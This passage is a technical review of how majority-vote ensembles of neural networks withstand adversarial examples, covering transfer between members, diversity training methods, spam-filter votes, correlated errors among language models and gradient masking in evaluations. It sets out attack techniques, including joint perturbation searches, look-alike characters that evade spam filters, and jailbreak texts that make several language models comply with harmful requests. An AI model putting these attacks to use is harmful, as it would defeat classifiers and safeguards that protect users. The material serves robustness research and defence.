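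Yazdani and colleagues found a similar collapse with a smaller ensemble and more images. They compared ten networks of one architecture with ten whose architectures varied in the number of layers and filters. They then trained both ensembles further with a loss that penalizes similarity between members' outputs. All their attacks used $\kappa=0$. To attack two members, they added the two smallest of the ten perturbations, as Liang and Samavi had done.

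| Ensemble | MNIST, 1 attacked | MNIST, 2 attacked | MNIST, 2 attacked, with noise | CIFAR-10, 1 attacked | CIFAR-10, 2 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 89.4% | 31.8% | 82.1% | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| Varied architecture | 91.0% | 33.7% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Same, diversity training | 90.4% | 32.6% | 83.9% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Varied, diversity training | 91.5% | 34.1% | 86.7% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

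Attacking two members out of ten cut the accuracy of the MNIST vote to 32% to 34%, although by counting alone the vote should survive four. Varying the architectures and training for diversity together gained a little over two percentage points. The nine variant architectures only added layers or filters to a common base, so the experiment doesn't show how an ensemble of very different members would do. *Supplementary Materials for DENL* (Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi, 2023) breaks the wrong answers down by label. When all members had the same architecture and had not yet been trained for diversity, the vote went to the attacker's chosen label on 45.8% of the attacked digits and to another wrong label on 22.4%. The fooled members thus tended to give the same wrong label, which is the worst case for a vote.

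In both studies, noise greatly helped on MNIST against combined perturbations but made the vote less accurate against an attack on a single member. Under the single-member attack, adding noise lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 86.0% with fifty networks, and from 89.4% to 80.6% with ten of the same architecture. Yazdani and colleagues note that the longer journal version of the earlier work, Liang and Samavi (2023), *Advanced defensive distillation with ensemble voting and noisy logits*, reports the same effect.

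### Why the digits fared worse than the photographs

Liang and Samavi observe that transfer differs between the two datasets and suggest trying a third, but they do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is the training data. They trained each MNIST network on its own 1,100 digits, and these networks averaged 94.0% accuracy on held-out images. They trained every CIFAR-10 network on the same 45,000 photographs, because small training sets had made those networks too inaccurate, and the average accuracy was 72.4%. The MNIST vote did much worse than the CIFAR-10 vote, which is the opposite of what we would expect if separate training data made members less likely to fail together.

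Small training sets could conceivably have hurt the MNIST networks in some other way. Yazdani and colleagues provide a check, since they divided the digits among the networks in the first round of training but trained every network on the whole set in the second. The vote stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. The check is only partial because the second round started from the weights of the first, but it suggests that dividing the data was probably not the main cause.

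The size of the perturbations is a more plausible explanation. To fool one network, Yazdani and colleagues had to change a digit by about 14.5% of the image's $L_2$ norm, but a photograph by only 2.3%. The CIFAR-10 photographs seem to lie so close to each network's decision boundary that a tiny change is enough to fool it, but such a change is less likely to carry the image across the other networks' boundaries. A digit has to move further, and two such changes added together may carry it across most of the boundaries. The attack on three of fifty members supports this explanation. Digits that the vote still classified correctly had changed by 12% on average, while those that it assigned to the attacker's label had changed by almost 30%.

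If this explanation is right, a vote on CIFAR-10 should also fail when the attacker makes larger changes, as Zhou and colleagues found. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 20 made the average change to a photograph about three and a half times as large, and the accuracy of the ten-member vote fell from 87.3% to 63.7%. The 88.9% that Liang and Samavi measured on CIFAR-10 was probably due largely to the small perturbations. However, size cannot be the only factor, because Zhou and colleagues' projected gradient attacks made larger changes but reduced accuracy less.

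### What the percentages leave out

Liang and Samavi used very few images, with 15 originals for the attacks on one member, 30 for two and 20 for three. Trying nine wrong labels for each of the 20 originals gave 180 tests, but the nine altered copies of a digit are not independent observations. (Their set-up table lists 180 tests for two members and 270 for three, but the percentages fit only if the two entries are swapped.) If the copies of each digit tend to succeed or fail together, the 22.2% has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. The collapse is not in doubt, because Yazdani and colleagues reproduced it with 256 originals, but small differences between rows of the fifty-network table mean little.

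The CIFAR-10 tests with two and three attacked members used different photographs, which may explain why attacking three seems to do less harm than attacking two. Before any attack, the vote had misclassified three of the 30 photographs in the two-member test but only one of the 20 in the three-member test. If those photographs stayed wrong throughout, the vote kept 95.5% of its originally correct answers when two members were attacked and 93.6% when three were, so attacking three did more harm, and both attacks changed very few answers.

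Yazdani and colleagues removed this complication by using only images that the ensemble had classified correctly before the attack. Their percentages therefore measure the share of correct answers that survive, which is how a CIFAR-10 ensemble with an ordinary accuracy of 80.8% could score 94.5% under attack. Multiplying an ensemble's ordinary accuracy by this share gives an estimate of its accuracy on all images, if images that were wrong beforehand stay wrong. For the same-architecture ensemble with two attacked members, the estimate is about 74%.

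The abstention rule makes the fifty-network results look better for a different reason. Liang and Samavi leave abstentions out of both the right answers and the total, and they do not report how many there were, but some of the counts can be worked out from the percentages. For three attacked MNIST members they report 83.471%, which with 180 tests can only be 101 right answers out of 121. The ensemble must have abstained on the other 59 images, about a third of the total. It answered 56% of all the images correctly, compared with 72% when it used noise and always answered, but its wrong answers fell from 50 to 20.

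The same calculation for two attacked CIFAR-10 members gives 197 right out of 215 answers, with 55 abstentions. The reported 91.6% is therefore 73% of all images, below the 87% without abstention. With three attacked CIFAR-10 members, the ensemble abstained on at least 48 of 180 images, so the reported 98.5% is at most 72% of all images. Abstention may well suit an operator who can pass doubtful cases to a person, but it is much less useful for a system that has to act on every image.

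### How hard the attackers tried

All these attackers were trying to fool particular members rather than win the vote. With $\kappa=0$, the altered image lies just across one network's decision boundary, where another network may easily classify it differently. The superimposition attacks then keep only the smallest perturbations. This makes the attack harder to notice, as intended, but in these experiments the images that fooled the vote had usually been altered more than those that didn't.

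Adding perturbations is also a crude way to use knowledge of several members. The second perturbation can partly undo the first, and neither paper gives a figure for how often a combined image still fooled the members it came from. An attacker who knows a set $K$ of members could instead search for one change that fools all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\sum_{i\in K} f_i(x+\delta)$$

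Here $f_i$ is the Carlini-Wagner penalty for member $i$, with $\kappa$ above zero so that every known member is wrong by a clear margin. The attacker could also leave one known member out of the sum and use it to check whether the change also fools a network not used in the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a joint search of this kind. The researchers trained several substitutes for the file classifier Magika, varying the number and size of the layers, and optimised each attack against their combined loss before trying it on the real classifier.

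In the tests with noise, both groups left the noise on while they crafted the images, so it disturbed the attack as well as the vote. In the attack on two of fifty members, the digits that the vote classified correctly had been changed by an average of 9.6% with noise and 14.6% without. Some of the improvement from 66.3% to 94.1% may therefore come from weaker attack images. An attacker with a full copy of two members could switch off the noise while crafting the images, and the published tables do not cover that case.

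Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who aims at a vote. They drew ten networks from a pool of 100, crafted images that defeated the vote of those ten, and tested the images on a vote of another ten from the same pool. The two groups would share one network on average. The new vote resisted well at $\kappa=0$, but at $\kappa=5$ and above it did worse than a single one of its members. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the weak members. It is also what the jury theorem predicts in reverse, since a majority vote makes a wrong label more certain once most members are likely to choose it.

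A low score in any of these experiments is firm evidence that a vote can fail, since even a weak attack defeated it. Any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could still defeat a vote that scored well.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly turned to related questions, and a direct repeat with a stronger attacker who knows only two or three voters is hard to find. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three networks with quite different architectures: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Their majority rule outputs a label only if at least two networks agree on it. They report that the combination stays more accurate than single networks under one-step and projected gradient attacks, especially when it adds up weighted probabilities instead of counting votes. However,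 a three-member majority vote can tolerate little transfer of an attack between networks, because once one network is fooled, a mistake by either of the others prevents the system from outputting the right label.

*Learning from Peers* (2025) crafts images against each member of an ensemble and measures how often they fool each of the others. Its new training method gave the lowest rates of those compared. These pairwise rates are useful for choosing members, but they do not determine the outcome of a vote. If ten networks were each fooled by 20% of the images aimed at another member, the vote would do well if they failed on different images and badly if they failed on the same ones.

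Hsu and colleagues consider a defender who notices that an attack works on the deployed model and switches to another model of nearly equal accuracy. In their tests with small decision trees on criminal-justice data, a more diverse collection of models gave higher accuracy under attack after the switch. A vote, however, requires enough members to resist the attack at the same time, rather than the one good replacement that switching requires. Keeping more models available also lets an attacker who sees them reconstruct more of the training data.

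In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count the different altered inputs that an attacker who knows every model needs to break a given share of a pool of $M$ models. They divide the smallest such number by $M$, so a low value means that a few inputs break many models. In a majority vote, the members vote on one input at a time, so several inputs that each break a few members do not defeat the vote. A single input that breaks more than half the pool may well defeat it, depending on whether the broken members agree on a wrong label.

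On MNIST, breaking a pool took more inputs when its networks had varied architectures than when they all shared one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then took twenty varied networks and trained them further on labels from a single teacher network. After that, fewer inputs were enough to break 85% of the pool. Each network by itself was about as easy to attack as before, so testing the networks one by one would have missed the change.

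The researchers found a similar trend in language models, where the attacker adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply. Breaking all eight models in a pool from five developers took 5.4 different attack texts on average. This fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied pool of six, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Using voters from different developers may therefore give less protection than it seems to if the developers have trained their models on the same source.

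## Why an input aimed at a few members fools the others

The attack on three of fifty digit networks reduced the correct label's vote count by about 37, although the perturbation was made using only those three. The other networks had different weights and were trained on different digits, but they shared a task with the attacked networks, which is often enough for a perturbation to fool them too.

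### From shared features to shared errors

Networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to pick up many of the same features, such as the edge of a wing or the texture of fur. A network's loss gradient shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. If two networks rely on the same features, the same pixel changes raise both networks' losses, so their gradients point in similar directions. An attacker who follows one network's gradient therefore also moves the image towards the other network's decision boundary, and a large enough move crosses both boundaries. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) write in *n-ML* that the accepted explanation for why these inputs transfer between networks is that each network's gradient is a good approximation of the others'.

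This has several compatible explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise that networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs. If a network's score for an image $x$ is $w \cdot x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the image, so many tiny changes can add up. With 3,072 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, the score can move by about 4.8. The same perturbation would move the score of a network with similar weights by nearly as much.

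A second explanation is the number of harmful directions. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier work in which adversarial examples filled a continuous subspace of about 25 dimensions, and two networks shared a significant part of it. An attacker can therefore choose among many directions, and blocking one leaves the rest.

Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Networks learn these fragile patterns because they improve accuracy on ordinary images. If that is right, training with a new random seed won't do much to prevent transfer, because the patterns are in the data and the next network will probably learn them too.

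### Two linear classifiers at 60 degrees

Suppose two linear classifiers both label an image correctly. Each has a weight vector of length 1, the angle between the two vectors is 60°, and the image lies at distance 1 from each decision boundary. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves the image a distance $r$ straight towards that classifier's boundary. The two scores become

$$s_1 = 1 - r, \qquad s_2 = 1 - r\cos 60^\circ = 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

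A classifier errs once its score falls below zero. A move slightly longer than 1 fools only the first classifier, and a move longer than 2 fools both. The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa=0$ stops just past 1, so its images would not transfer to the second classifier here. Increasing $\kappa$ pushes the image further, and a large enough $\kappa$ fools the second classifier too.

An attacker who knows both classifiers can do better by moving the input along the line halfway between the two weight vectors. A move of length $r$ lowers each score by $r\cos 30^\circ$, or $0.87r$, so a move of about 1.15 fools both. If the vectors were at right angles, an attack on one classifier would never affect the other, but an attacker who knew both could still fool them with a move of only 1.41.

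Transfer can also work in only one direction. If the angle is still 60° but the image is at distance 2 from the first boundary and 1 from the second, an attack that gets just past the first boundary also gets just past the second. An attack on the second classifier moves the image by only 1 and leaves it 1.5 away from the first boundary. Unequal distances are enough to produce the asymmetry in this example, although Ravikumar and colleagues note that some researchers cite asymmetric transfer as evidence that aligned boundaries can't be the whole explanation.

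### How closely real perturbations line up

Devvrit and colleagues measured these angles for adversarially trained networks. They trained two networks with each of five methods, using different starting weights, and attacked every network separately on CIFAR-10. They averaged the cosine of the angle between the perturbations found for two networks on the same image. The table gives the results for projected gradient descent.

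| Training method | Second network, same method | Closest other method | Furthest other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.485 | 0.435 | 0.200 |
| MART | 0.477 | 0.365 | 0.203 |
| TRADES-AWP | 0.510 | 0.435 | 0.210 |
| PGD | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| PGD+HE | 0.490 | 0.328 | 0.203 |

For every method, the closest match was another network trained the same way. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave the same pattern with somewhat lower cosines, from 0.16 to 0.41. But mixing methods does not guarantee a wide angle, since TRADES and its variant TRADES-AWP were closer to each other (0.435) than two plain PGD networks were (0.24).

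Even the least similar pairs have a good deal in common. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78°, which is close to a right angle, but two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. In the linear example, a cosine of 0.5 means an attacker must move an image twice as far to fool the second classifier, and a cosine of 0.2 means five times as far. Real boundaries curve, so these multiples are only a rough guide, and Devvrit and colleagues doubt that the cosine is a perfect measure of diversity.

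They therefore measured transfer directly when choosing three networks from a pool of seven. They attacked the networks one at a time and, for each possible trio, counted the resulting images that at least two members still labelled correctly. The trio with the highest count later had 59.8% robust accuracy under attacks on the whole vote, compared with 57.4% for their original trio.

Undefended networks are much easier to fool by transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of ResNet18, a common image network, from different seeds and counted how many of the images that fooled one copy also fooled another. They used only images that both copies had classified correctly before the attack.

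| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average $L_2$ change | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, limit 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=30$ | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| DeepFool (looks for the nearest boundary) | 0.41 | 5.5% |

The attacks that stop at the decision boundary hardly transfer, as the linear example suggests, but the larger changes nearly always do. This fits the earlier explanation of why votes on CIFAR-10 seemed resistant to minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbations.

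The first row suggests that voting would work poorly. If each other network is right on only about 10% of the altered images, a strict majority of them can be right on at most about 20%, because every correct result needs more than half the votes. Zhou and colleagues measured 84.8% for a vote of ten networks at almost the same budget, but their attack was much weaker than that of Ravikumar and colleagues, who ran 40 steps and accepted any wrong label.

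They also found that the choice of seed made no difference to transfer, while differences in architecture and coarser rounding of the input reduced it. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, had a large effect. With $\kappa=30$, 88% of images made on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fooled networks trained with Adam, another optimiser, but only 15% of images made on Adam networks fooled those trained with stochastic gradient descent. The perturbations made on Adam networks were about a quarter as large, so unequal distances to the boundary may explain much of this gap.

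### What the angle leaves out

An attack can transfer between real networks even when their gradients are perpendicular, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one image. Two decision boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere and still zigzag so closely around each other that an image crossing one will soon cross the other.

A theorem in *TRS* (2021) covers both the angle and this roughness. Suppose an attacker makes a change of $L_2$ size at most $\varepsilon$ to push networks $F$ and $G$ towards the same wrong label. The chance that both networks start out right and end up giving that label is at most

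$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on ordinary data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network assigns to the attacker's label before the attack. $S$ is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast they change as the image changes, so a smooth network has a small $\beta$. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive, so it covers only small perturbations.

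The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, the same quantity as the 0.87 in the linear example. It measures how much progress an attacker can make against both networks at once. Making parallel gradients perpendicular lowers the bracket only from 2 to 1.71, while halving $B$ halves the whole term. This suggests that gradient length and smoothness deserve at least as much attention as the angle.

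The paper also proves a lower bound, roughly of the form $C - k\sqrt{1-S'}$, where $S'$ is the smallest cosine and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. So some transfer is unavoidable if the gradients align everywhere and the attack works well against the first network. Both bounds depend on extreme values over all possible inputs, which are very hard to measure in a real network, so the bounds are more useful for choosing a training method than for certifying a particular ensemble.

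### Training the members to differ

Several training methods add a term to the usual loss to reduce transfer. In the formulas below, CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a network gives the right label a high probability. The gradient of member $i$'s loss with respect to the input is $g_i$.

Pang and colleagues designed ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, to make members disagree about which wrong labels are most plausible. For a photograph of a cat, one member might rank "dog" second and another "frog". The loss is

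$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i - a\,H(\bar p) - b\log\det(M^\top M)$$

where $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the members' average prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. Each column of $M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these columns span, which is largest when they are perpendicular. With ten labels there are only nine wrong ones, so the volume is zero for more than nine members. ADP also changes only the outputs on training images and places no direct limit on the gradients.

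Kariyappa and Qureshi's method penalises aligned gradients through a term called the gradient alignment loss, or GAL:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i + \lambda\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i,g_j)\big)$$

The exponential in the penalty gives the most weight to the pairs of gradients that are most closely aligned. With two members, the penalty is smallest when their gradients point in opposite directions. Three gradients can't all be opposite one another, so with three members the penalty is smallest when the gradients are 120° apart. An attacker who knows two of the three members can still raise both of their losses by moving the input in the direction halfway between their gradients, and two of the three votes decide the outcome.

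Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, apply a similar penalty inside the network. For each pair of members they compute the gradient of every chosen hidden layer's summed output with respect to the input, and add up the cosines between matching layers. If $R_{ij}$ is the average of this sum over the training images, the loss is

$$\gamma_1\sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i + \gamma_2\sum_{i<j} R_{ij}$$

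One defense constrains the first seven convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and combines three networks by majority vote. Constraining only three layers raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.1% to 92.5% but made transferred attacks more successful.

DVERGE tries to give each member different fragile features. It takes two training images, say a ship and a cat, and changes the ship slightly until a hidden layer of member $j$ represents it much like the cat. A person still sees a ship. Every other member $i$ then learns to call the altered image a ship:

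$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_{\text{ship}}\big)$$

where $x'_j$ is the image altered for member $j$. Each member thus learns to ignore weaknesses that another member has. This is close to adversarial training, except that the altered images come from the other members.

TRS adds a smoothness term to the gradient penalty. For each pair of members, it adds

$$\lambda_a|\cos(g_i,g_j)| + \lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|g_i(\hat x)\|_2+\|g_j(\hat x)\|_2\big)$$

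The absolute value favours perpendicular gradients over opposite ones, because members that respond in opposite ways to the same change might contradict each other on ordinary images. The second term flattens the loss at the steepest point found near each training image.

Yazdani and colleagues penalise correlated outputs in DENL. Their loss is $-(R_{TL}-\lambda R_{LL})$, where $R_{TL}$ is the average correlation between the members' outputs and the true labels, and $R_{LL}$ is the average correlation between pairs of members. The two terms partly conflict, because two accurate networks' outputs correlate simply by following the true labels. Neither term measures how the outputs change under attack, which may be why the gain against attacks on two members was so small.

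Alam and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10, using three-member ensembles. They crafted images against a separate ensemble of three networks and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.07, more than twice the common limit of 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.1% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| ADP | 93.0% | 23.5% | 3.1% |
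| GAL | 91.2% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 28.9% | 9.7% |
| PARL | 91.1% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

PARL did best against the stronger attack but lost two points of ordinary accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so none of these ensembles was much use against that attack.

The tests in *TRS* were harsher in that the attacker made 18 attempts on each image, using separate ensembles of three, five and eight networks, and needed only one to succeed. At a budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble kept over 25% accuracy, while ADP, GAL, DVERGE and the other methods tested all fell below 6%. On MNIST at 0.4, it kept over 85%, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE, the next best.

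The same researchers also measured transfer between the members of each ensemble. Only DVERGE and TRS kept it low. GAL failed to do so even though it penalises aligned gradients directly, and this failure supports the theorem's emphasis on smoothness. Without its smoothness term, TRS offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows every member.

The surrogate networks in the *TRS* tests were not trained for diversity. An attacker who knew about the defence could train surrogates with its diversity method, which would be a harder test.

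### Assigning different wrong answers

Sharif and colleagues did run such a test on their own defence, n-ML, named after N-version programming. They train the members to be wrong in different ways under attack, rather than to stay right. The ensemble outputs a label only if at least $\tau$ members agree on it, and otherwise treats the input as an attack.

Each member gets its own derangement $d$, a reshuffling of the labels in which no label stays in place. If an attacker changes a horse so that ordinary networks call it a bird, one member might learn to call it a ship and another a truck. The training loss for a member is

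$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(\tilde x,t)\in\tilde D}\mathrm{CE}(\tilde x,d[t])$$

The first sum covers ordinary images. The second covers adversarial examples $\tilde x$ aimed at label $t$, and rewards the member for answering $d[t]$. With ten labels, up to nine members can have derangements that all differ from one another at every label. If all nine answer as trained, an image aimed at "bird" receives one vote for each of the nine other labels, including the right one, and the ensemble abstains.

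On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks made ordinary networks output the attacker's label 98.6% of the time, but succeeded against n-ML members less than 0.01% of the time. The members gave more than 99.9% of the attacked images the wrong label that the derangement called for, as they were trained to. On traffic signs they did this for only about half of the images, but they still gave the attacker's label to fewer than 1.4%.

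In a test where the attacker was unaware of the defence, nine members correctly labelled 94.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and no attack within 8/255 succeeded. A single adversarially trained network correctly labelled 87.2% of ordinary images, and 14.0% of attacks fooled it. In a test on traffic signs, the attacker trained a separate n-ML ensemble with other derangements and made attacks against that. Nine members labelled 98.3% of ordinary signs correctly, and 1.6% of the attacks succeeded against them.

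In these success rates, a refusal counts as a win for the defender, although an attacker can force a refusal more easily than a wrong answer, as with Liang and Samavi's abstention rule. A high threshold also causes refusals on ordinary images. When all five members of a smaller ensemble had to agree, they gave the right label for 84.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The figure would have been 69.3% if their errors had been independent, so the members' tendency to fail together, usually a weakness, helped here.

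The method needs many labels. With only two there is just one derangement, and every fooled member gives the same wrong answer.

### Spam filters

Spam detection has only two labels, and a spammer wants the filter to output "not spam". In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) altered spam text messages in several ways and tested them against votes of three, five and seven models. They used one set of publicly available models and one they had trained themselves. The table gives the share of spam that a majority vote still caught.

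| Models | Change to the message | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 96.3% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Public | Invisible characters | 89.3% | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| Public | Look-alike characters | 35.2% | 34.7% | 24.7% |
| Own | None | 99.2% | 95.9% | 89.0% |
| Own | Invisible characters | 76.8% | 44.4% | 20.2% |
| Own | Look-alike characters | 45.4% | 31.6% | 17.6% |

A vote of three models held up fairly well against some of the changes, and adding more models usually made the vote worse. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", defeated most votes of three. They probably disrupt every model in the same way, by turning a familiar word into a string that the model has rarely or never seen.

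The larger groups also included weaker models, because Salman and colleagues started with their best three and added others, such as a random forest that caught only 7.1% of look-alike spam by itself. A vote could even do worse than the average model in the group. The seven public models caught an average of 40.7% of look-alike spam individually, but only 24.7% by majority vote.

Making one member stronger helped the majority vote only a little. Salman and colleagues replaced one of their best three models with an adversarially trained version, which raised that member's score on look-alike spam from 41.3% to 79.7%. The majority vote's score rose only from 45.4% to 48.6%, because the stronger model still needed another member to vote with it.

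Letting a minority of models flag a message worked much better, and the seven public models then caught 83.4% of look-alike spam. This rule also causes more false alarms on legitimate messages, which may be unacceptable for messages such as a bank's login codes.

### Shared errors in current language models

Many language models can fail together even on inputs that no attacker has perturbed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. About half of the mistakes on the 51 items that all nine got wrong were incorrect verdicts of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

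Forecasting errors are even more similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the earlier formula for effective votes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

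Like the pairwise transfer rates discussed earlier, these correlations do not determine the outcome of a vote. Suppose two ensembles each have three members that are wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two members' errors. In the first ensemble, either all three members are wrong or exactly one is, and the four possible cases are equally likely. The majority is wrong in one of them, or 25% of the time. In the second, either no member is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely cases, and the majority is wrong in three of them, or 75% of the time.

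In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that if all members are wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no vote among them can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time, and that pairwise correlations do not determine $\beta$. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

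The shared failures were more common on some other tasks, at 7.9% for programming problems and 12.7% for graduate science questions without multiple-choice options. In a smaller pool of 15 models tested on a mixed set of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. Choosing voters from different providers therefore removed only a small part of the correlation.

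## Attacks on the vote when every member is known

An attacker who knows every member can count the votes on any image before submitting it, so the attack doesn't need to transfer from other models. The attacker has to find one permitted change to the image that makes enough members fail together.

### Where the members fail together

Suppose an attacker can change a photograph of a horse only by brightening or darkening it by up to 10 units. Members A, B and C all label the original correctly, and each errs only within some range of brightness. For the table, suppose also that members that err agree on one wrong label.

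| Change in brightness | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 to −5 | right | right | wrong | right |
| +4 to +6 | wrong | right | right | right |
| +6 to +7 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| +7 to +9 | right | wrong | right | right |

The attacker can fool any single member, but the vote fails only between +6 and +7, where A and B both fail. If B's failures began at +8 instead, no permitted change would defeat the vote, although the attacker could still fool each member individually.

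More generally, let $R_i$ be the set of permitted changes on which member $i$ gives a wrong label. With an odd number $n$ of members, the right label keeps a strict majority under every permitted change exactly when

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;|\{i : \delta\in R_i\}| < \frac{n+1}{2}$$

The vote depends on which members the same change fools together, so testing the members one at a time reveals little about it. Devvrit and colleagues built a vote from three adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies of 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9%. Even if those figures were exact, the vote's robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 28% and 100%. It can't be lower than 28% because at least two of the three networks must be robust on at least that share of the images. It would be 100% if no permitted change fooled two networks together.

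### Why the strongest members may not help

In the brightness example, the vote would fail between +6 and +7 even if C were a perfect network, because A and B are a majority.

A vote can therefore be less robust than its best member. For example, suppose three linear classifiers have perpendicular weight vectors, and an image lies at distances 1, 2 and 3 from their decision boundaries. A change of length $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, about 2.24, can bring the image to the first two boundaries, and a slightly longer change in the same direction makes the vote wrong. The third classifier alone would withstand any change shorter than 3.

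Whether summing the scores would do better than voting depends on the mix of members. If the three boundaries are parallel, the vote fails at the middle distance and the summed score fails at the average distance. With one weak member, at distances of 1, 4 and 4, the vote holds until 4 and the sum only until 3. With one strong member, at distances of 1, 1 and 4, the vote fails at 1 and the sum at 2, because the vote gains nothing from the strong member's extra distance.

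Adding members raises the attacker's costs only up to a point. Suppose all the linear members are at distance $d$, every pair of weight vectors has cosine $c$, and the attacker must fool $m$ of them. The shortest change that reaches all $m$ boundaries has $L_2$ length

$$r = d\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}}$$

The fraction matches the formula for the effective number of independent votes, with the cosine in place of the correlation. Devvrit and colleagues measured average cosines between roughly 0.2 and 0.5 for perturbations of adversarially trained networks. At 0.2, defeating a vote of three requires a change 1.29 times as long as defeating a single member, and adding members can't raise this factor above 2.24. At 0.5, the factor is 1.15 for three members and at most 1.41 for any number. These figures are rough guides, but they suggest that a large vote over similar networks won't be many times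 harder to defeat than one network.

### Why a vote can look safer than it is

A count of votes gives projected gradient descent no direction to follow. In the example, the vote is two to one for "horse" at brightness changes of +5.8, +5.9 and +5.95. The slope at +5.9 is zero, so the attack stays there, even though increasing the change by only 0.1 would succeed.

Researchers call this gradient masking: adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradient doesn't lead to them. It can greatly inflate the measured robust accuracy.

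*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) took three networks trained with ADP, one of the diversity methods, and combined them both by voting and by summing their logits. When it reproduced the defence's original evaluation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, the vote scored 41.6% and the summed logits 3.4%. Under the paper's own stronger attack, the scores were 0.3% and 0.2%. The vote added almost no robustness, and nearly all of its apparent advantage came from making adversarial inputs harder to find.

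They also blame gradients that cancel out, a side effect of training members to differ. Three gradients of equal length set 120° apart, the arrangement the GAL penalty favours, sum to zero. An attacker who follows the sum has no direction to move in, even though a step halfway between two of the gradients could still defeat the vote.

Averaging probabilities can also cause masking, because softmax flattens when a network is confident. With two labels, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.2 when $p$ is 0.73 but only about 0.007 when $p$ is 0.993.

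### How evaluators search for a joint failure

Evaluators use the members' own gradients to find a promising image and then count the real votes on it.

The simplest method is to attack the ensemble as if it summed its members' logits. The sum is smooth, so any standard attack works on it, and an image that fools the sum will often fool the vote as well. According to Devvrit and colleagues, this was the only method in the literature for attacking votes before their work. It can fail because one overconfident member can change the sum's label without changing the result of the vote.

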